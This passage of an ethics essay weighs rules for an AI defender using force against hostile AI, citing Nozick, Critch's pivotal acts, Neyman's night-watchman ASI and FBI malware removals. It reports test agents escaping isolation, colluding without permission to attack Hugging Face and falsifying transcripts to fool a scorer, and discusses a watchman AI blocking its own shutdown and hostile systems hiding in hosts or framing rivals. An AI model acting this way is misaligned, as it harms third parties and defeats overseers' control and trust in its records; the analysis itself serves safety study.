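This is the whole-world reading of the constraint, used as a permission. The defender adds up everyone's expected crossings,

N(a) = Σⱼ Σᵢ V(j → i | a),

and may do a if N(a) is less than N(nothing). If it must minimise the total, it has to choose the act with the lowest N.

Counting boundary crossings does not settle the pacemaker case unless someone decides that the crossing of the woman's boundary counts for more, because halting H and stopping the pacemaker are one crossing each. If H runs as 200 copies, each with its own boundary, halting them all to save 100 people increases the total, so an attacker could protect itself by making more copies. Designers could leave attackers out of the count, but they would then be relying on forfeiture or on the exemption for machines.

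Lakin reluctantly considered this rule when Leventov, a commenter, raised the case of killing Hitler. In *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he compared it to the way some deontological theories sometimes permit murder, but wondered whether there might be another way. Forfeiture is another way, because Hitler was responsible for a war of aggression, so killing him could be justified without a sum over everyone's boundaries. Leventov doubted that any simple rule would follow from boundaries. He saw deontology, virtue ethics and consequentialism as engineering techniques that could each improve an AI's ethical behaviour, but none was necessary or sufficient.

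The two rules differ most when the defender can save people by harming bystanders. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick calls a theory that minimises rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights". He rejects it because rights limit what each agent may do and are not a quantity to optimise. Course notes from Pomona College apply this to a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. The sheriff may not kill that person, and he faces no conflict of duties because he is not required to prevent others from killing.

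Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. One person may accept a painful operation for her own later benefit, but when someone sacrifices her for others, no larger being both bears the burden and receives the benefit. He says there is "no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others", a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him. The article objects that a utilitarian doesn't have to believe in a larger being, since she can hold that it is rational to reduce burdens no matter who bears them. Nozick would need a further argument that burdens and benefits can be weighed only within a life.

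Even if he is right about this, the constraint might have a limit. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, says Nozick's discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". One can think a person's rights are hard to outweigh without thinking they can never be outweighed. This would allow a compromise in which a crossing the defender causes counts k times as much as one it prevents.

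### A procedure agreed in advance

The rules so far describe when force is right, and the defender applies them. Another approach is to settle beforehand who decides. The defender may do a only if

K(a, e) = yes,

where e is the evidence and K is a procedure that the parties fixed before the conflict and that the defender can't change by itself.

The fullest proposal of this kind is Neyman (2025), *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The term "night-watchman" comes from Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman assumes that alignment is basically solved, but that the United States, China and others are racing towards ASI and might go to war over it. Under the proposal, these countries would agree on what the night watchman may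 do and verify its training. Neyman later learned that Drexler and davidad had discussed a very similar idea in 2022, under almost the same name.

The night watchman AI would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary crime to governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would first warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Where the agreement was unclear, a panel could interpret it, or the AI could simulate what a named panel would decide. A consensus of the major powers could amend the AI's duties or retire it. Neyman also suggests dividing the work, so that one system proposes an action, another checks that it is within the rules and a third carries it out. This would help keep a defender from judging its own case.

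Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, explains why prior agreement matters. He had heard dozens of people argue, at least a dozen of them seriously, that the first group to build a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence) should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force, for example by hacking, sending tiny robots to destroy hardware, or making threats. Critch accepts that one careless project could cause human extinction, but he thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Rivals who learn of it have reason to fear for their property and even their lives, so they race harder and take more risks. A team that sees itself as opposed to the rest of the world will work badly with others, and eventually its own members will work badly together. If the team gets a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use that system quickly.

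Critch agrees that humanity should be able to destroy the hardware of an out-of-control AI, for example with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want the companies that build AGI to plan this. They could instead demonstrate dangerous capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help to regulate them. His sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends many acts by many people and institutions over one decisive act, because many acts may require less extreme risks, though they are harder to coordinate.

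The main objection is that the outsiders may not help. A commenter wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan" when most institutions don't share the concern. Another commenter, trying to paraphrase Eliezer Yudkowsky's disagreement with Critch, raised the extreme possibility that every workable strategy includes something politically unthinkable. A defence of the idea, *Pivotal acts means something specific*, adds that general warnings against heroism can't show whether the present situation is an exception. These objections make a fair case that waiting for agreement could be fatal, but they don't answer Critch's point that rivals will react to the plan whether or not it is justified.

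Neyman's proposal goes well beyond stopping attacks by having the night watchman prevent training runs that might produce a comparable ASI, or audit the systems to make sure they would not do anything it would prevent. To stop a training run, it may have to enter somebody's data centre although nobody there has crossed a boundary. Neyman says this need not limit other AIs permanently, because the night watchman would keep improving itself and so could allow stronger ones. But they would remain weaker than it, or under its supervision. The night watchman would also stop anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims outside the agreed procedure.

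Several commenters found this alarming. One thought a global monopoly on force was close to global authoritarianism and preferred freedom and faster progress in defensive technology, but was open to several night watchmen with separate territories. Another said that "initiating violence" becomes ambiguous in the hardest cases, such as China sending police officers to arrest people in Taiwan. A third pointed out that if war is no longer the last resort, whatever replaces it will influence every negotiation, which is the problem of fallback points that Critch began with. A procedure can settle who decides, but its designers still have to write rules for the use of force, and they would probably draw on forfeiture or minimisation.

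### One hundred crossings against five

The rules give clearly different results when an act harms bystanders. Suppose H is about to stop 100 pacemakers. The defender can burn out H's computers with an electromagnetic pulse, but the pulse will also stop the pacemakers of five people in the street outside. Each stopped pacemaker counts as one crossing, and so does the destruction of H.

| Rule | Does it allow the pulse? | Reason |
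|---|---|---|
| Exempting machines | No | The five people are protected |
| Forfeiture alone | No | The five have forfeited nothing |
| Forfeiture with a lesser-evil exception | Probably | It saves 20 people for each one harmed |
| Shield | No | The pulse acts on others, not on the victims' boundaries |
| Minimising crossings | Yes | The total falls from 100 to 6 |
| Agreed procedure | It depends on the terms | An agreement could include or exclude such emergencies |

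The first refusal might not hold if the five expected crossings were spread over five million people. Each would then face a risk of one in a million, which could be low enough for a limit on the risk to each person to allow the pulse.

The lesser-evil exception depends on what else the defender could do. McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense* argues that a victim should break a threatener's arm rather than injure an innocent bystander less severely, because the threatener is liable to be harmed. Similarly, the defender should accept doing much more damage to H to spare the people in the street. Minimisation doesn't distinguish between harm to the liable and harm to the innocent. Suppose the defender could shield 90 of the 100 pacemakers without hurting anybody. Ten people would still be harmed, whereas the pulse would cause six crossings, so the minimiser would choose the pulse even though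 it would commit all six crossings itself.

To reflect Arneson's point, designers could apply a weight k to the crossings that the defender causes. If H is left out, the pulse passes when 100 ≥ 5k, so k can be at most 20. Philosophers who think turning the trolley is permissible accept a ratio of at least five to one in that case. Nobody has derived the right number for a defender.

The wishes of the 100 might also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on self-defence describes one view on which a rescuer must not count the benefit to anyone who validly refuses rescue. If designers required ten rescues for each bystander harmed, a pulse that harmed five bystanders would need 50 willing beneficiaries. If 60 of the 100 refused to be saved if it meant strangers would die, only 40 would count, and the defender could not use the pulse.

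The five in the street might also have their own defender. If the pulse is justified as the lesser evil, philosophers disagree about whether the five may resist it. Some say that anyone who threatens innocent people is liable to defensive force, however good the reason. McMahan thinks the person under threat may not kill the rescuer but may harmlessly block the rescue, while Helen Frowe thinks they may do neither. Unless designers settle in advance whether resistance is allowed, two defenders that both follow a forfeiture rule could fight each other.

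### Predicted attacks

In these examples, the defender knows that the attack is coming. Minimisation considers only the expected number of crossings, so a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 crossings counts the same as 100 certain ones. The pulse would then be just as permissible against a system that was 99 per cent likely to be harmless.

Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of attacking, and striking it costs 50 crossings, mostly to bystanders. A strike today would succeed with probability 0.9. If the defender waits a month, it will know whether the system is hostile, but a strike will then succeed with probability 0.5. The expected number of crossings that each choice saves is:

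| Size of the attack | Strike today | Wait, and strike only if hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 crossings | 90 − 50 = 40 | 50 − 5 = 45 |
| 2,000 crossings | 180 − 50 = 130 | 100 − 5 = 95 |

If the predicted attack doubles in size, striking today becomes the better choice, even with no new evidence that the system is hostile. Since an attack by a powerful AI could kill everyone, a minimiser could justify a strike on very little evidence.

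Forfeiture gives more protection against this. Ferzan bases it on the attacker's voluntary choice to violate someone's rights, and a system that might attack next year hasn't made that choice. She also holds that an attacker forfeits its rights only to people who know they must use defensive force, and someone acting on a 10 per cent estimate doesn't know that.

But forfeiture can't exclude pre-emption altogether. Suppose a prisoner of war faces five riflemen who are about to execute him unlawfully. Only one rifle has a live round, and none of them knows which. He has a hidden gun, and killing any one of them will scare off the rest. Most people would let him shoot before they fire, even at a rifleman with blanks, because the riflemen have committed themselves and the exact timing of his shot matters little. A defender could stretch this case by taking "about to attack" to mean within seconds,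 then within days, then as soon as the system is capable of attacking. Necessity also favours striking early, since waiting is gentler but often less likely to work. Designers could require evidence of a definite step towards an attack, such as code written to break into a particular hospital, but that would let some fast attacks succeed.

According to Reason's review of Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, acts that only risk violating rights are the crucial cases for Nozick's argument about when an agency may use force. Nozick devotes a chapter to them, which the review describes as only a partial theory.

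A prediction can also cause the attack it predicts. If the defender announces that it will destroy H once H becomes strong enough, H has a reason to strike first. Ferzan argues that someone who insults a rival in order to provoke a punch loses the right to defend himself against that punch. A similar limit would stop a defender from justifying force by citing a response it had deliberately provoked. The hostile system could also exploit predictions by planting evidence that a harmless competitor was about to attack, so that the defender would destroy the competitor.

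### Drawing the boundary too wide

The defender can also change what counts as an attack by redrawing its boundary. In the earlier system with a perfect boundary, each coin toss reaches the inside only through the passive boundary, and infiltration is zero. If the defender relabels the passive boundary as part of the inside, the environment writes a fresh coin toss directly into this larger inside at every step. Infiltration rises to 1 bit, although nothing else has changed. Similarly, if the night clerk counted her telephone as part of her mind, everyone who rang her would have crossed her boundary.

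Under forfeiture, each caller then becomes an attacker. If designers measure proportion by harm, the response should stay small, because a telephone call does little harm. If they measure it by infiltration, a call may carry more bits than an injury, and the defender could claim that cutting off the caller's electricity was a mild reply. Under minimisation, a company that sends one advertisement to ten million people becomes responsible for ten million crossings, and the five people in the street hardly affect the total.

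A partial remedy is to draw everyone's boundaries by the same method. If ringing the clerk is an attack on her, then the defender attacks H whenever it sends H a message, and the defender could do almost nothing without crossing boundaries itself. A defender that counts its own crossings therefore has a reason not to draw boundaries widely. The remedy doesn't help under the exemption for machines, because H then has no protected boundary. A minimiser could also accept its own crossings if it claimed to prevent many more.

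It would be safer for someone other than the defender to set the boundaries before any conflict, which could be done through an agreed procedure. But the parties can also agree to a wide boundary. Neyman's night watchman treats the construction of a comparable ASI as a threat to its ability to keep the peace, so its protected region in effect extends into every large data centre on Earth. Its builders would have to decide how early in a training run it may intervene, and whether someone else must first confirm that the new system is dangerous.

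## Hostile systems running inside other people's boundaries

The hostile AI in the pacemaker example ran on its own computers in an empty building, but many real attackers use machines that belong to someone else. Suppose Alice, who runs a small accounting firm, keeps her server in a data centre with 400 other customers. A hostile program, H, has got into the server without her knowledge and is trying to take over the network of Bob's clinic. H also has idle copies on 1,000 other machines, whose owners are also unaware of them.

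The boundaries are nested:

data centre ⊃ Alice's server ⊃ H

Bob's clinic is outside all of them. Anyone who wants to halt H from outside must first cross Alice's boundary, although Alice isn't attacking anybody and is one of H's victims.

H's presence also complicates davidad's test for a crossing, which compares an act with what would have happened without it. H has already made Alice's server behave unlike an ordinary accounting server, so deleting H makes the server more predictable and may not count as a crossing. A defender that threw H out and used the server for its own purposes would also pass the test, provided it disturbed the server no more than H had. Under Critch's condition, by contrast, the deletion violates Alice's boundary even if she would have been grateful for it, because her own decisions did not let the defender in.

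### Four ways to stop the attack

The defender could block H's traffic at the edge of Bob's network, ask Alice to remove H, delete H without asking her, or disable the whole data centre. The five rules for using force give these answers:

| Rule | Block traffic at Bob's edge | Ask Alice | Delete H without asking | Disable the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempting machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only bodies have boundaries | Yes, if only bodies have boundaries and nobody is hurt |
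| Forfeiture alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shield | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minimising crossings | Yes, unless another act prevents more | Yes, unless another act prevents more | Yes, if H threatens enough people | Only if it prevents more crossings than it causes |
| Agreed procedure | Yes, on any likely terms | Yes, on any likely terms | It depends on the terms | It depends on the terms |

Blocking the traffic is uncontroversial if Bob agrees, because he may refuse any message he likes. But this would also block Alice's ordinary messages, which come from the same address. If she does the clinic's accounts, Bob's staff may not get paid on time. H could also still attack somebody else. Asking Alice is just as uncontroversial, and an invitation from her would be enough to permit intervention, but she may be on holiday, or H may read the message before she does.

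The rules conflict over the deletion. Under forfeiture, H has lost its protection but Alice has kept hers. McMahan's view that a careful driver is liable when her car goes out of control makes Alice's protection less certain. If the same is true of people who connect servers to the internet, Alice has lost some protection too, and so has everyone else who connects a server without knowing how to secure it.

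Minimisation strongly favours deleting H without asking Alice. Suppose H will attack 500 networks, including Bob's. Each network that H takes over counts as one crossing, as does each customer's server that the defender enters or switches off. Doing nothing leads to 500 crossings, blocking traffic at Bob's edge leads to 499, and disabling the data centre leads to 401. Asking Alice leads to an expected 200 if she has a 60 per cent chance of removing H in time. Deleting H without asking leads to one.

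A defender that must minimise the total would therefore ask Alice only if it were more than 99.8 per cent sure that she would remove H in time. If it couldn't delete H and Alice didn't answer, it would cut off 400 customers who had nothing to do with the attack. Forfeiture with an exception for the lesser evil would probably let the defender enter one server to delete H and spare 500 networks, but probably wouldn't let it harm 401 customers to spare those 500.

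### Why exempting machines does not protect their hosts

How the exemption for machines affects Alice depends on where her boundary runs, even though H is a machine and nobody has to worry about its rights.

If her boundary is only her body, her server is unprotected. The defender may delete H, but it may also wipe the server and her clients' records, and it could do so even if H had never been there.

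If Alice's boundary includes her property, the defender can't reach H, the hostile program on her server, without crossing that boundary. Exempting H from protection then makes no practical difference, since H is still inside a protected region. Designers could narrow the exemption to hostile programs and keep ordinary servers protected, but they would still need a reason to let the defender through Alice's boundary, because entering her server may wrong her even if halting H doesn't wrong H.

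### When the FBI entered private computers

American courts have dealt with cases like Alice's. In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into email servers running the company's Exchange software and left behind *web shells*, small programs that let them back in. Microsoft published a warning on 2 March. Owners removed the web shells from thousands of machines, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. On 13 April, the Justice Department (2021) announced that the FBI had removed one hacking group's remaining web shells from hundreds of computers in the United States.

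The legal basis was Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. It lets a magistrate judge authorise a remote search of illegally damaged computers if the computers are in five or more judicial districts. The affidavit in the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) argues that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the files, because the files were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill.

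The warrant identified each web shell by its exact location on a server. For 14 days from 9 April, the FBI could copy and delete those files, but it could not copy other content or change how the servers worked. It had tested the delete command on its own server and briefed an outside expert. It also asked to delay notice to the owners until as late as 9 May, since hackers who heard of the operation might change the web shells first. The law firm Alston & Bird thought that removing malware without the owner's knowledge appeared to be new for the FBI.

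The operation did only what the warrant described. It did not repair the flaws in Exchange or look for other malware, so hackers could still have been in an owner's network after the FBI removed the web shell. The FBI said it had removed the web shells from "as many systems as it was able to".

The operation against PlugX, a program that hackers sponsored by China used to steal files, took more than four months. French police had gained access to the server that sent commands to PlugX, and one command made the program delete itself. The Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the FBI and its partners had used this command to remove PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The FBI needed nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January.

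The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth warrant gives the same legal basis as in 2021. The FBI had tested the command, found that it did not affect legitimate files, and planned to send it only to computers in the United States. The affidavit asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025. A judge had issued the first warrant on 28 August 2024, so someone whose computer the FBI cleaned that week may have heard nothing for more than four months.

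In April 2026, the FBI changed the settings of routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked in more than 23 states. According to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*, it changed thousands of devices without their owners' prior knowledge. The Justice Department said that owners could reverse the changes at any time by resetting their routers. But in an earlier operation against Moobot, a network of hijacked routers, the department warned that resetting a router without changing its default password would leave it open to reinfection.

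### What a warrant adds to a boundary

Boundaries alone do little to settle whether the PlugX command was acceptable. The command arguably did not cross the malware's own boundary, because it arrived through the channel PlugX normally used for orders, and PlugX's own rules produced the deletion. But it entered the owner's computer by a route the owner had never opened. Under Critch's condition, the command would violate the boundary of the owner, who benefited from it, but not that of the malware.

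The warrants required a decision by someone outside the FBI and specified which machines the FBI could enter, what it could do there and for how long. Critch's *boundary protocols* would have to specify much the same things, but with the owner's consent, whereas a warrant allows entry without asking the owner.

A limit on infiltration can't replace the narrow command. Deleting a web shell and deleting a client's tax records may change about the same number of bits on Alice's server, but only the second harms her. Copying all her files might not count as infiltration, since the information flows outward. The warrants distinguished these acts by naming the file or program that the FBI could delete and forbidding it to take other content.

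Notifying the owner afterwards does not change the measured size of a crossing either, but it matters to Alice, who can then check for damage, complain, and fix the flaw that let H in. After the Exchange operation, the FBI emailed the owners it could identify and asked internet providers to contact others. In the PlugX case, it relied on internet providers and public announcements, so some owners may never have learned what happened.

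This was still weaker than consent, because owners couldn't argue against the sealed applications beforehand. The warrants also applied only within the country, while H's copies could be in any country. And the process was slow compared with an AI. The warrant began 38 days after Microsoft's warning about Exchange, partly because the authorities first urged owners to act for themselves. A defender might get a ruling much faster from an automated court, but the court's judgement would need as much checking as the defender's.

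### Cutting off the controller

Sometimes the authorities can stop malware without entering most of the infected machines. The FBI removed Cyclops Blink, another Russian program, only from the devices that passed on commands. According to the Justice Department, this disrupted Russian control over thousands of others. In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany seized servers and web domains to disrupt four networks of hijacked devices. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the networks had infected more than three million devices.

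The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes a similar operation that November. With court authorisation, investigators removed Gootloader from over 100 servers and seized the American domain names that criminals used to control it. The malware had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. A defender that minimised its boundary crossings would prefer acting on the servers and domain names to entering all 25,000 computers, and the computers' owners probably would too.

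Cutting malware off from its controller works best when the malware depends on orders from a few places. Justice Department officials describe the Sality network as decentralised, with infected computers passing commands directly to one another. The security company CrowdStrike and its government partners had to disrupt it through those connections. If each copy of H could plan for itself, cutting off its controller might not stop it, and the defender would again face 1,000 owners who knew nothing about it.

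### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

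The agents crossed the boundaries of several parties. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report lists OpenAI's own research systems, Hugging Face's systems, a user's account on an unnamed online service, and a computing environment that a customer rented from the cloud company Modal. Modal said that its own platform was not compromised. So when one system runs inside another, an attacker can cross the inner system's boundary while using only the outer system's ordinary channels.

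It took about nine days to identify the source of the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could say that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and on 20 July the two companies found that they had traced the same stolen credentials. Neither company's records had been enough to identify the source with confidence.

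A defender that struck back on 13 July might have hit the wrong party, because the agents were using the stranger's account and the Modal customer's environment. If the defender had traced the agents only as far as either one, it would have found someone as innocent as Alice.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents without entering anyone else's systems, because the agents were running on OpenAI's own. It had several opportunities. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents in an earlier run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI found that one of its internal services had been seriously compromised and took it offline. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the runs that led to the attack began that day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act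 on several warnings.

OpenAI disabled the evaluation on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so this part of the account relies on OpenAI's own report.

Hugging Face also defended itself within its own boundary by closing the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. These measures, which the shield rule allows, protected Hugging Face but could not stop the agents from trying elsewhere. Agents were still compromising OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

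The intrusion would have counted as crossing a formal boundary around Hugging Face, but the missed opportunities were at OpenAI, where people had to decide whether to stop their own agents. The case is also easier than Alice's because OpenAI had built the agents, employed security staff and wanted the attack to end. Someone who rents out servers to criminals might be just as able to stop them but refuse.

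### A thousand innocent systems for every ten hostile ones

The defender has to identify H before any of the rules can help. Suppose that 10 of a million systems are hostile, and that a detector gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time for hostile and innocent systems alike. It will almost certainly find all ten. But it will also make a mistake about one in a thousand of the 999,990 innocent systems:

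999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

The detector flags about 1,010 systems, 10 of which are hostile, so the chance that a flagged system is hostile is about 1 per cent. The detector is wrong about very few systems overall, but hostile systems are so rare that most of its alarms are false.

Suppose a forfeiture rule requires the defender to be 95 per cent sure that a system is hostile. Even if the detector finds all ten hostile systems, it can raise no more than about one false alarm for every 1.9 million innocent systems. A second test with the same accuracy would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about one, which raises the chance that a flagged system is hostile to about 91 per cent. A third would raise it above 99 per cent. These figures assume that the tests make independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same misleading log file, the second and third tests add nothing.

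A defender that minimises total boundary crossings doesn't need the extra tests. If 10 of the 1,010 flagged systems are hostile and each would cross 1,000 boundaries, wiping all 1,010 causes about 1,010 crossings and prevents 10,000. The defender would wipe about 1,000 innocent people's machines and count the result as a large improvement.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the defender responds. If it blocks traffic from the flagged systems, 1,000 innocent owners have trouble reaching Bob for a while. If it asks the owners, they get a message they didn't need. If it sends a command that deletes a specific piece of malware, the command should do nothing on a machine that doesn't have it. If it disables the data centres where the flagged systems run, it could cut off hundreds of customers for each mistake.

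In the PlugX operation, the FBI could confirm that a computer was infected before acting on it. It waited for PlugX to respond and then used a command that only PlugX would execute. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the malware's command server since September 2023, about ten times the number of machines the FBI later cleaned. The two figures measure different things, since one computer can use several addresses over time and some owners may have removed PlugX themselves. A defender that attacked every address could have harmed many people whose computers were not infected.

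### Hiding among protected parties and framing them

The error rate also holds only if hostile systems don't react to the detector or the rules. But stricter protection for innocent hosts gives hostile systems more reason to hide in them. If forfeiture protects Alice's server and leaves H's own computers open to attack, H has a reason to move into Alice's server. A hospital's computers would be even better for H, because interrupting them could kill someone.

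Minimising crossings gives H a different incentive, which is to hide on many machines. Suppose H threatens 100 people and has hidden on 200 machines that the defender can clean only by wiping them. If H's copies are too unobtrusive to count as crossings, attacking H would cause 200 crossings and prevent 100, so the defender wouldn't attack. Designers could exclude harm to copies of H from the count, but excluding harm to the 200 owners would remove the owners' protection. Under an agreed procedure, H would look for hosts in countries that hadn't signed the agreement.

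Attackers already disguise where they are. Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network behind attacks on NASA* (2026) describes a group that hijacked devices around the world and sent its attacks through them. Some of the devices were near the targets, so the traffic seemed to come from somewhere other than the group's real location. The group may only have wanted to stay hidden, but a defender that answered such traffic with force would have attacked the owners of the devices.

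A hostile system could exploit this deliberately by making a competitor look like an attacker, so that the defender destroys the competitor. Framing many systems would also help it hide. If H adds 1,000 framed systems to the 1,010 that the detector flags, the chance that any flagged system is hostile falls from about 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. An investigator then has twice as many cases to examine, and the records may be unreliable. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer rather than frame anyone, but the false records could also have misled an investigator who trusted them.

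Narrow responses make both tactics less rewarding. If the defender only blocks hostile traffic at Bob's edge, someone who frames Alice can cut her off from Bob but can't get her server destroyed. If the defender deletes only H, an attacker who plants H on a competitor's server will just get it removed, with the rest of the server left alone. If a judge can authorise that deletion without the host's consent, attackers can no longer protect H by running it on a protected server.

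These advantages depend on being able to separate H from everything around it. Each web shell was a single file, and PlugX had a built-in command to remove itself. If H were a capable AI, it might rewrite the software that Alice's firm relies on until her accounts no longer worked without H. Deleting H would then shut down her business, however narrow the command.
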